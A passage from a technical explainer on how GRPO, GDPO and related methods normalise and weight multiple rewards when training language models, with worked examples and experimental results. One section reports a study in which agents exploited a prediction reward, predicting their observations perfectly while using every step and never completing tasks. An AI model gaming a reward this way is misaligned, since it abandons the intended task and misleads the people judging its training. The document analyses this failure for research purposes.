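| B (correct, short) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 0.98 |
| C (wrong, short) | −1.00 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1.00 | −1.13 | −2.13 | −1.26 |

The correct short answer now has a clearly higher advantage than the others, and training no longer discourages the correct long one. Correctness and brevity each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, up from 0.14 for correctness and down from 0.99 for brevity.

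However, training would still slightly encourage C, the wrong short answer, almost as strongly as it encourages the correct long one. C loses 1 for being wrong but gains 1.13 for being short. Batch normalisation cannot correct this, because it divides all four numbers by the same amount. If the batch contained only this group, the numbers would become 0.11, 1.31, 0.09 and −1.51.

Separate normalisation gives the rewards equal influence, so the designer has to express any preference for correctness through the weights. With a brevity weight of 0.5, the advantages before batch normalisation are 0.58, 1.42, −0.43 and −1.57, which rank the responses in the order the designer wanted. C has a negative advantage whenever the brevity weight is below 0.88. A weight of just 1.02 would rank C above A.

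Squaring the brevity scores would also reverse the order of A and C. The scores become 4, 64, 81 and 1, and the advantages become 0.06, 1.75, 0.22 and −2.03. The designer still has to choose how to score brevity, even though the units no longer matter.

Separate normalisation also makes the trade-off between rewards depend on the group. In this group, a correct answer is worth about 7 points of brevity, because the gap between right and wrong is 2 standardised units and each brevity point is worth 0.28. If the brevity scores had been 4, 6, 6 and 4, their standard deviation would have been 1 and a correct answer would have been worth only 2 points. Under sum-then-normalise with equal weights, a correct answer is worth exactly 1 point in every group. This is a poor rate for a maths model, but the designer can calculate it in advance and change it. When the units are meaningful and the designer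 knows how many tokens a correct answer is worth, adding the rewards first preserves that trade-off.

### Does adding first destroy information?

Liu and colleagues give a reason for GDPO other than scale. They say that GRPO maps different combinations of rewards to the same advantages, so the policy update cannot reflect their differences.

The main example from Liu and colleagues has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so a response's total reward is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the first response scores 0 on both rewards. The totals are (0, 1) if the second response scores 1 on one reward, and (0, 2) if it scores 1 on both. GRPO gives advantages of (−0.71, 0.71) in both cases. GDPO, before batch normalisation, gives (−0.71, 0.71) in the first case and (−1.41, 1.41) in the second. Liu and colleagues argue that a response that satisfies both requirements should produce the stronger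 signal.

The calculation is right, but the loss of information it shows can also occur with a single reward. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of ±0.71 unless the rewards tie, however large the gap between them. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, also separates the two cases, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. GRPO still encourages the better response and discourages the worse one within each group, but it loses information about how much one prompt should count relative to another.

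*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training models to write image captions, gives a more general form of the argument. It proves that if the other responses in a prompt's group are fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward. Two responses with the same total therefore get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. Normalising each reward separately can give them different advantages.

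The paper illustrates this with a group of three responses, two of which score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18) on two rewards. The third scores either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), both of which total 1. GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.71 in both cases, while separate normalisation gives −0.06 and 0.01, which differ only slightly. Separate normalisation has a larger effect on the size of the advantages. All the totals are between 1 and 1.05, and GRPO scales this small gap up into large advantages, whereas separate normalisation keeps every response's advantage close to zero.

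### An example that still collapses

Separate normalisation can also give the same advantage to responses with different rewards. Suppose one reward gives three responses scores of 1, 1 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0 and 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. The standardised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward, and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second. They cancel when added, so GDPO's advantages are all zero as well.

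Two equally weighted rewards also cancel after separate normalisation whenever $r_1+r_2=c$ for every response, where $c$ is a constant. Since $r_2=c-r_1$, the two rewards have the same standard deviation, and a response above average on one is equally far below average on the other. The normalised rewards therefore satisfy $z_2=-z_1$, and their sum is zero. With unequal weights, the sum is $(w_1-w_2)z_1$, and the reward with the larger weight determines how the responses are ranked.

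The lay summary of Liu and colleagues' ICML version explains the collapse with a trade-off of this kind: GRPO can give identical scores to an accurate but verbose response and a brief but wrong one. But if these are the only two responses in the group and each reward is 0 or 1, GDPO also gives them identical scores, because each is ahead on one reward and equally far behind on the other.

In larger groups, the other responses can break the tie, but not always in favour of the better answer. Consider two groups of four, with right-or-wrong correctness and a brevity reward of 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one:

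| Group | Response | Sum-then-normalise | Normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, two short ones | correct, long | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| | wrong, short (two responses) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | wrong, long | −1.73 | −1.58 |
| Two correct answers, one short one | correct, long (two responses) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| | wrong, short | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| | wrong, long | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the correct long answer and the wrong short one the same advantage in both groups. Separate normalisation distinguishes them, but it favours the answer whose success is rarer in the group. In the second group, short answers are rarer than correct ones, so the wrong answer gets the higher advantage, even though the designer gave both rewards the same weight.

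### Are more distinct advantages better?

Liu and colleagues count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces more than GRPO, and the difference grows with the number of responses or rewards. They interpret the higher count as a more expressive training signal.

The number of distinct advantages is weak evidence on its own, because adding a random number to every advantage would make nearly all of them distinct without adding any information. Separate normalisation isn't random, but some of the distinctions it makes come from the make-up of the group, as the last example shows. Any method that reduces several rewards to one number must also treat some different combinations as equal. Within a given group, normalise-then-sum is a weighted sum of the original rewards, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation.

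A better argument for the method is that it makes the relative sizes of the advantages sensible. A stronger update seems reasonable when one response beats another on every reward, and a weaker one may be reasonable when the rewards disagree, because equal weights give no reason to prefer either response. The benefit depends on whether the standardised rewards measure quality well, which only experiments can settle.

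### Tool calling

In the tool-calling experiments, Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, for 100 steps, using 512 prompts per step and four responses per prompt. The format reward checks that the required fields appear in the right order. The correctness reward compares the tool names, their parameters and the parameter values with a reference answer, and rescales the result to between −3 and 3.

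The team trained each model five times with each method and tested it on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tasks that require calls to outside software. These are the averages over the five runs:

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0.0% |
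| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both accuracy and format for both models. Its lead was 2.6 percentage points in accuracy and 4.3 in format for the smaller model, and 1.7 and 0.6 points for the larger one. The benchmark table doesn't report variation across runs, so the smallest difference could be chance. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from reinforcement learning itself rather than the choice of method.

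During training, GDPO reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO, although the number of steps it needed to learn the format varied more between runs. Neither method did well on tasks that need several turns of conversation. The 1.5B model solved 2.0% of them after GRPO and 2.5% after GDPO.

More distinct advantages don't by themselves ensure better training. Removing the division by the standard deviation slightly increases the number of distinct sets of advantages, but the model trained this way never produced the correct format, while the untrained model did so 4.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that this change can make training unstable.

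Within a group, the two rewards had the same relative influence in this arm as in GRPO, so a difference in their balance cannot explain why GRPO reached 76.3% and this arm 0%. The explanation may be how much each group influences training compared with other groups. When the responses to a prompt differ only in format, GRPO scales their advantages to a standard deviation of 1. Without the division, that standard deviation is at most 0.5, while a group with very different correctness scores can have one of 2 or more. The format signal would then be small both within groups and across them, and GDPO strengthens it in both respects.

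### Maths with a length limit

Liu and colleagues then trained three models on about 40,000 competition-level maths problems. Two were DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The two rewards therefore had the same range, unlike those in the tool-calling task. Training lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per prompt.

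The team tested the models on five sets of maths problems and allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The hardest trade-off was on the 2024 problems from AIME, a US competition for school students:

| Model | Measure on AIME | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
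| | over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | over 4,000 tokens | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

"Untrained" here means before this round of reinforcement learning. On AIME, the three models were more accurate after GDPO than after GRPO, by 6.3, 2.9 and 2.3 points, and they exceeded the length limit less often. But as their responses became shorter, all three still lost accuracy with GDPO compared with before training, by 0.4, 2.3 and 6.8 points.

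Results on the other four benchmarks were more favourable. Across all five benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than the untrained model in 10 of 15 cases. It was more accurate than GRPO in 10 cases, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. Those four cases all involved the two larger models, and the difference was at most 0.9 points. GDPO kept more responses within the length limit than GRPO did in all 15 cases, so it improved length control more consistently than accuracy.

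The training curves also show that the model still learned the easier reward first when each reward was normalised separately. With both methods, the 1.5B model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness score began falling again and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO continued to improve on both measures.

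### Code with two or three rewards

For the coding experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B DeepSeek-R1 model for 400 steps on 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the share of test cases that the program passed. Another was a length reward that the model received only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third reward for code that ran without errors. The table gives the average share of test cases passed on four sets of problems:

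| Problems | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate on the test cases was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's, and its responses exceeded the length limit about as often. With three rewards, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower, and its rate of programs that crashed or failed to compile was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

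Adding the third reward also lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four sets, by 3.3 points on Taco. This may be because the rewards have equal influence, so each new reward with the same weight reduces the others' share of the advantage.

Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for the maths and coding results. Their comparisons also do not separate GDPO's two changes to GRPO, separate standardisation of each reward and batch normalisation, because they tested GDPO without batch normalisation but not GRPO with it. Adding batch normalisation to GRPO would probably make little difference. GRPO already gives the same spread of advantages to every group whose responses differ in total reward, so dividing all the advantages by one number would mostly change the size of the step. Separate standardisation is therefore the more likely source of GDPO's gains. The experiments do not show whether it helps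 by balancing the rewards or by preserving more distinctions between responses, because it does both.

### Which training libraries offer it?

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, includes both methods of combining rewards. The *TRL documentation* lists `sum_then_normalize` as the default for the setting `multi_objective_aggregation`, so a developer who supplies several reward functions and keeps the default gets the method in which a reward's scale affects its influence.

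Changing the value to `normalize_then_sum` switches on GDPO, including its batch normalisation. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the methods the library implements, the setting only has an effect with more than one reward function. Standardising cancels any weights written into the reward functions themselves, so developers who switch need to move them to the separate `reward_weights` setting, which applies them afterwards.

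Liu and colleagues have also published their own implementations, based on the training libraries TRL, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL. Their TRL version replaces one standardisation of the total with a loop over the rewards and a final division over the batch. This requires no additional models or responses, so a team can compare the two methods on its own task with little more than a second training run.

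## What happens when a reward stops varying?

The spread of each reward within a group changes as the model learns, so the balance between rewards can shift during training even if the designer changes nothing. When every response in a group earns the same score on one reward, the advantage depends only on the rewards that still vary. In the grid-world experiment, that could be the lava penalty alone.

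### How variances move

Easy rewards rise quickly and then flatten. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiments, the average length reward was near its maximum after about 100 steps, so the model had little left to gain from it.

For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability $p$, all $G$ independent responses to a prompt get the same score with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With 16 responses, a group almost never has uniform rewards at $p=0.5$, but 19% of groups do at $p=0.9$ and 85% do at $p=0.99$. Smaller groups are uniform more often, with 66% of groups of four uniform at $p=0.9$. The formula is symmetric, so a reward that the model earns 10% of the time is uniform as often as one it earns 90% of the time, but because all the responses fail. A reward that is hard to earn may therefore be uniform at first, vary while the model is learning, and become uniform again once the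 model has mastered it.

A nearly saturated reward can still produce very large advantages when it does vary. If one response in 16 exceeds a length limit, its standardised length score is $-\sqrt{15}$, or about −3.87, while the other 15 score only 0.26 each. The large negative score helps enforce the limit, but it also gives a single mistake by an automatic checker a lot of influence.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models on about 4,300 saturated maths problems, which each model had solved in all eight attempts. These problems gave GRPO little variation in reward to learn from. The average score on eight benchmarks rose from 28.2 to 28.9 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for the 4-billion one. Problems also become saturated during training. The team periodically rechecked those outside the saturated set and found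 that another 443 had joined it by step 80.

### Why the coefficient cancels

Suppose a model gives four correct answers to a problem, three short and one long. Correctness earns 1, and the designer subtracts a small penalty $\lambda$ from the long answer. The totals are $1$, $1$, $1$ and $1-\lambda$, with a mean of $1-\lambda/4$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}\lambda/4$. Under sum-then-normalise, the advantage of the long answer is

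$$\frac{(1-\lambda)-(1-\lambda/4)}{\sqrt{3}\lambda/4}=\frac{-3\lambda/4}{\sqrt{3}\lambda/4}=-\sqrt{3}\approx-1.73.$$

The size of the penalty cancels out, so the long answer gets −1.73 and each short one gets 0.58, whether $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.001. If the fourth answer had been wrong instead of long, with no length penalty, the totals would have been 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the wrong answer would also have received −1.73. Training therefore discourages a correct long answer in one group as strongly as a wrong answer in another, even if the designer meant the length penalty only as a tie-breaker.

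A secondary reward that takes over in this way can still be useful, but its quality then matters much more. Yang and colleagues added different rewards to correctness on their saturated problems. Adding a score from a learned reward model raised the benchmark average from GRPO's 28.9 to 29.6 for the smaller model and from 38.7 to 40.2 for the larger. Adding a reward for varied reasoning instead lowered the average to 28.0 and 35.1 respectively.

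Creating an advantage without adding any information was also unreliable. The team added three imaginary zero scores when calculating each group's mean and standard deviation, so every correct response received the same positive advantage. The average rose to 30.7 for the smaller model but fell to 35.9 for the larger. The best results, 31.5 and 41.2, came from asking the model to write two wrong solutions for each group of eight, so that correctness varied again.

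### How GDPO keeps a small weight small

In the group of four correct answers, correctness contributes nothing under GDPO, and the long answer's standardised length score is −1.73. GDPO applies the weights after standardising, so a length weight of 0.01 makes the long answer's weighted sum −0.017.

The final division over the batch leaves this number small as long as correctness varies in enough other groups. Suppose length varies in every group, correctness varies in half of them, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted sums have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the long answer's advantage is −0.024. If correctness varies in only 1% of groups, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 and the advantage becomes −0.17. If correctness varies in no group, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantage returns to −1.73.

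GDPO therefore preserves the ratio between the weights, but not the absolute strength of the length pressure. As correctness saturates across the batch, the standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it enlarges every remaining advantage. If a team trained only on problems the model already solves, a small weight on the length reward would do almost nothing to limit the length pressure.

### How standardising inflates trivial differences

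Separate standardisation also discards the size of the differences between responses. Four responses of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens have standardised lengths of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens have exactly the same standardised lengths. A reward for brevity reverses the signs, so training favours the shortest response equally strongly in both groups, even though saving three tokens in the first group is worthless.

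The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero also suppresses differences caused by rounding errors. It only has a noticeable effect when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant or smaller. This is the advantage of the long correct answer under sum-then-normalise, for two common values:

| Length penalty | No constant | Constant of 0.000001 | Constant of 0.0001 |
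|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 0.01 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.69 |
| 0.001 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −1.41 |
| 0.0001 | −1.73 | −1.69 | −0.52 |
| 0.00001 | −1.73 | −1.41 | −0.07 |

A penalty of 0.01 is small beside a correctness reward of 1, but it is still far too large for either constant to reduce its standardised scores much. The effect also depends on the units. If the designer measures length in tokens, a constant of 0.0001 has almost no effect on the group of 1,000 to 1,003 tokens. If the designer measures it as a fraction of a 4,000-token budget, the same constant reduces the extreme scores from ±1.34 to ±0.99. A larger constant would suppress trivial differences more, but the designer would have to know the scale of the reward to choose one, and standardisation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

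### Agents that learned to be predictable

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Yu Wang, shows how much damage a cancelled coefficient can do. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Each group contained four attempts at a task, with up to 50 steps per attempt. The reward was 10 for success and 0 for failure.

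At every step, the model also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location. A rule compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in this score, multiplied by a coefficient:

$$r_t=\lambda(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0).$$

All the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the extra reward could change the total for an attempt by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

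Early in training, however, all four attempts often failed. The task reward was then the same for all of them, so the steps differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. The training software standardised all the steps in a group together, up to 200 of them. A single value among 200 can lie about 14 standard deviations from the mean, compared with at most 1.73 among four. This explains how the advantages reached magnitudes of 7 to 9. Ordinary GRPO with four single responses would therefore amplify a small reward less.

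Yu Wang compared coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the 4-billion-parameter model. The three collapsed runs ended with success rates of at most 1%, compared with 49.5% for GRPO without the prediction reward. At 0.1, the model reached 34.4% by step 25, then declined to zero at step 85. The 8-billion-parameter model fell to zero by step 65 and the smallest model by step 30. The collapsed agents predicted their next observation perfectly, used all 50 steps and never completed the task. They had settled into the "dark room" of the paper's title, a situation where nothing surprising happens.

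Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model then reached 51.6% with the prediction reward and 52.6% without it, so the reward caused no harm but gave no benefit. Keeping the division and dropping groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Models did not recover when the gradual reduction of the coefficient ended after the decline had begun, or when the switch to the safer normalisation came after collapse.

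GDPO-style separate standardisation, with a small weight on the prediction reward, also avoided collapse. But in a final test on 140 tasks, the two models trained this way scored 27.9% and 32.1%, while matching models trained without the prediction reward scored 42.9% and 40.7%. The small weight kept the prediction reward from dominating training, but standardisation may have kept amplifying uninformative differences in prediction. Removing the division by the standard deviation gave the prediction reward slightly larger advantages than this method did, without doing harm, so the size of the advantages alone does not explain the lower scores.

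Low variation in the task reward can be enough to cause this failure, even when not every attempt in a group fails. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where agents receive partial scores, the prediction reward lowered success from 60.4% to 1.0% with a small catalogue and from 29.2% to 0.5% with a large one.

Most of the comparisons that isolate the cause come from single runs, and all the main experiments use one family of models. However, the collapse is much larger than the variation between healthy runs. According to the algebra, changing the coefficient should not prevent the collapse. This holds only until the coefficient is small enough for the invalid-action penalty or the constant in the denominator to dominate, at which point the prediction reward loses its influence.

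### Noise at low variance

The prediction reward was something the model could exploit. Random variation in a reward causes a different problem, which Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, analyse mathematically. They split a reward into a part that depends on the response and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $V$ is the total reward variance for a prompt, and GRPO estimates the gradient from $G$ responses, their Proposition N.1 states that

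$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2.$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient, $g$ is its expected value, and $s$ is the gradient of a response's log-probability. The left side is the average squared error. If the noise stays constant while the reward variance $V$ falls, the minimum error grows in proportion to $1/V$.

The ratio $\sigma^2/V$ cannot exceed 1, because $V$ includes the noise variance $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the ratio is 0.04 when $V=0.25$ and 0.5 when $V=0.02$. It reaches 1 at $V=0.01$, when noise accounts for all the differences in reward between responses.

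For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the useful signal and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The harm comes from combining prompts, because GRPO gives every prompt's group of responses the same spread of advantages. Noise from prompts with almost no real differences between responses can then obscure the signal from the others.

The proposition is proved for an idealised estimator and does not measure noise in a training run. A related experiment in *RAGEN-2* trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each step, prompts were ranked by reward variance, and each copy learned only from its assigned quarter of the ranking. The success rate was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter, 19.5% with the next, and 10.7% and 11.0% with the two lowest.

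To fix this, the team ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, usually 90%. Peak success on Sokoban rose from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO but fell slightly, from 12.1% to 11.7%, with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. This fits the theory, but PPO gained even more, from 12.9% to 28.9%, and it does not divide by each group's standard deviation either. Low-variance prompts must therefore harm training in other ways too. For example, the team notes that the KL penalty and similar terms keep their full strength when the reward signal is weak.

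Filtering can discard useful data. It lowered GRPO's peak success from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game in which the prompts had similar reward variances. It would also usually remove the group of four correct answers with a length penalty of 0.01, because the variance of that group's total reward is 10,000 times smaller than that of a group with three right answers and one wrong. But a designer who wants shorter answers may want the model to learn from such groups, because shortening is least risky on problems that the model always solves.

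### Group, batch or running statistics

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation adjusts immediately to the scale of each prompt's rewards. This is useful if a learned reward model scores responses to one prompt between 0 and 1 and responses to another between 0 and 10. But the standard deviation is estimated from only a few responses, and dividing by it removes information about whether the differences between their rewards were large or trivial.

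Using one standard deviation for the whole batch preserves those differences. If the algorithm still subtracts each group's mean but divides by a batch standard deviation of 0.4, the long correct answer with a penalty of 0.01 gets an advantage of −0.019 instead of −1.73. However, prompts with widely spread rewards then get more weight, even if the spread only reflects the rewards' units. The batch standard deviation also shrinks if most of the batch saturates.

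When there are several rewards, a designer can standardise each one using its own batch standard deviation. If lengths typically vary by 800 tokens within the groups of a batch, responses of 1,000 to 1,003 tokens get standardised scores of at most 0.002 in magnitude. Trivial differences therefore have little effect, and the designer's weights still have the same meaning whatever the units. GDPO normalises within each group first, which inflates trivial differences before its batch step.

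Limited evidence suggests that batch statistics help prevent collapse. Yu Wang gave the same prediction reward to agents trained with REINFORCE++, which standardises over the whole batch. These agents did not collapse, but they reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without the reward. Agents trained with GiGPO, which forms groups from individual steps but still divides by the group's standard deviation, did collapse. Each result comes from one run.

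A running estimate averages over many batches. For example, the algorithm can update a component's variance after each batch by

$$v_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,v_{\text{batch}}.$$

When a reward saturates, the estimate still reflects its earlier spread, so dividing by it doesn't suddenly magnify the few remaining differences. But the estimate also adapts slowly. With $\alpha=0.01$, an old value still has half its influence after 69 updates, which is a long time in a run of 100 or 500 steps. If the policy or the reward changes quickly, the divisor is out of date. Fixed divisors from earlier data, which Ichihara and colleagues used for translation, avoid sudden changes but cannot adapt.

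### Earlier answers: reward scaling and PopArt

Running statistics were common in reinforcement learning before GRPO. Many PPO implementations divide each reward by a running standard deviation of the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes this method. Dividing this way keeps the value model's targets in a manageable range, but the same behaviour can receive a different reward later in training. If several reward components have already been added together, a single divisor also leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

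PopArt, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Learning Values Across Many Orders of Magnitude*, addresses a further difficulty with changing scales. A value model that predicts standardised returns becomes wrong whenever the running mean $\mu$ or standard deviation $\sigma$ changes, because the same output now stands for a different return. PopArt corrects the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the model's last layer at each change:

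$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}.$$

For example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, an output of 1 stands for a return of 14. If the statistics change to 12 and 8, the correction turns the output into 0.25, which still stands for 14.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) extended PopArt to agents that learn many games at once, keeping separate statistics for each game so that games with high scores wouldn't dominate the updates. Separate statistics for each reward component would serve the same purpose in language-model training. GRPO has no value model, so it could use the running statistics without PopArt's correction to the last layer. The statistics would still lag behind changes in the rewards. If a component almost stopped varying, the running estimate of its spread would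 gradually shrink, amplifying the small differences that remained and giving the component influence again.

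## Should the weights adapt during training?

A fixed weight gives a reward the same importance at the end of training as at the start, even if the model mastered it in the first hundred steps. Between May and September 2026, five papers proposed methods that respond to the rewards' statistics during training. The methods differ in which rewards they weight more heavily. Two of them do less than they appear to, because they leave the balance between rewards within each group unchanged from GRPO.

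### Which rewards should count for more?

The simplest approach gives every reward equal influence throughout training, as GDPO does when the designer sets equal weights. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group, on the view that a large variance indicates a strong learning signal. SA-MRPO, the method in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives less weight to a reward whose average is already close to its maximum. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for each reward and raises the weight of any reward that falls short of it.

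*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how widely a reward's scores are spread relative to their average.

These principles can give very different answers. For a reward of 0 or 1, the model's success rate determines all three of the statistics below, and each method makes the weight proportional to one of them:

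| Success rate | Standard deviation (DVAO) | Coefficient of variation (SAW) | Distance from maximum (SA-MRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.36 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

All three methods give a reward less weight when the model earns it 95% of the time than when it earns it 50% of the time. DVAO gives the reward the same weight at 5% as at 95%, whereas SAW and SA-MRPO give it 19 times as much weight at 5% as at 95%.

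### Two methods that rescale the whole group

DVAO standardises each reward within the group and then multiplies the result by an adaptive weight:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}.$$

The designer's weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and the paper assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Since $\sigma_k z_{k,i}=r_{k,i}-\bar r_k$, multiplying by the standard deviation undoes the standardisation:

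$$\hat A_i^{\text{DVAO}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k z_{k,i}}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}.$$

The numerator is the response's total reward minus the group's average total, as in GRPO. Only the denominator differs from GRPO, which uses $\sigma_R$. All responses in a group share this denominator, so DVAO cannot change their order or the relative influence of the rewards.

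CorrGRPO, from Hu and colleagues, keeps the same numerator but divides by a number that depends on the correlations between the rewards:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{Corr}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_j \rho_{kj}}+\varepsilon}.$$

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. A reward that does not vary within the group adds nothing to the sum. The paper does not set a range for the rewards and leaves the designer to choose sensible units and weights. Hu and colleagues prove that, for each prompt, the reward part of the gradient points in the same direction as in GRPO and differs only in size.

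In the group of four responses to a maths problem, the distances from the average total are −2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and −4.5. GRPO divides them by 3.57, DVAO by 4.04 and CorrGRPO by 1.41:

| Response | GRPO | DVAO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) | −0.70 | −0.62 | −1.77 |
| B (correct, short) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 2.47 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 2.47 |
| D (wrong, long) | −1.26 | −1.12 | −3.18 |

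All three methods discourage the correct long answer, and they encourage the wrong short answer as strongly as the correct short one. Brevity is scored out of 10 here, which is outside the range DVAO assumes. Scoring it out of 1 puts A above C under GRPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO, so the designer still has to choose a suitable scale for the rewards.

Hu and colleagues' own example shows the same limit. One of its three rewards supplies 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO reduces the denominator from 3.94 to 2.32, which makes every advantage 1.7 times larger, but that reward still accounts for most of the difference between responses.

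### How prompts gain or lose influence

Changing the denominator does affect how much each prompt's group of responses counts in the batch. GRPO gives the advantages in every group a standard deviation of 1, provided the totals differ. Under DVAO it is

$$\frac{\sigma_R}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\le 1,$$

because the standard deviation of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations. This is why DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's, as Jiang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2. For two rewards with equal weighted standard deviations and a correlation of $\rho$, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. It is 0.71 if the rewards are uncorrelated and 0.5 if their correlation is −0.5, so prompts on which the rewards conflict count for less.

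When only one reward varies, the ratio is 1 and DVAO is identical to GRPO, so a minor reward can still dominate once correctness saturates. In the earlier group of four correct answers, the long one gets an advantage of −1.73, however small its length penalty. DVAO also gives such a group more influence than one where correctness and length both vary, unless the two rewards are perfectly correlated.

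CorrGRPO handles this case better. With one varying reward, the denominator is 1 (ignoring $\varepsilon$), and the advantage is the reward minus its mean, as in Dr. GRPO. A penalty of 0.01 on the long answer gives it an advantage of −0.0075. However, the size of the update depends on the reward's units. Multiplying every reward by ten makes CorrGRPO's advantages ten times larger but doesn't change GRPO's or DVAO's. The KL penalty's coefficient stays the same, so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the rewards.

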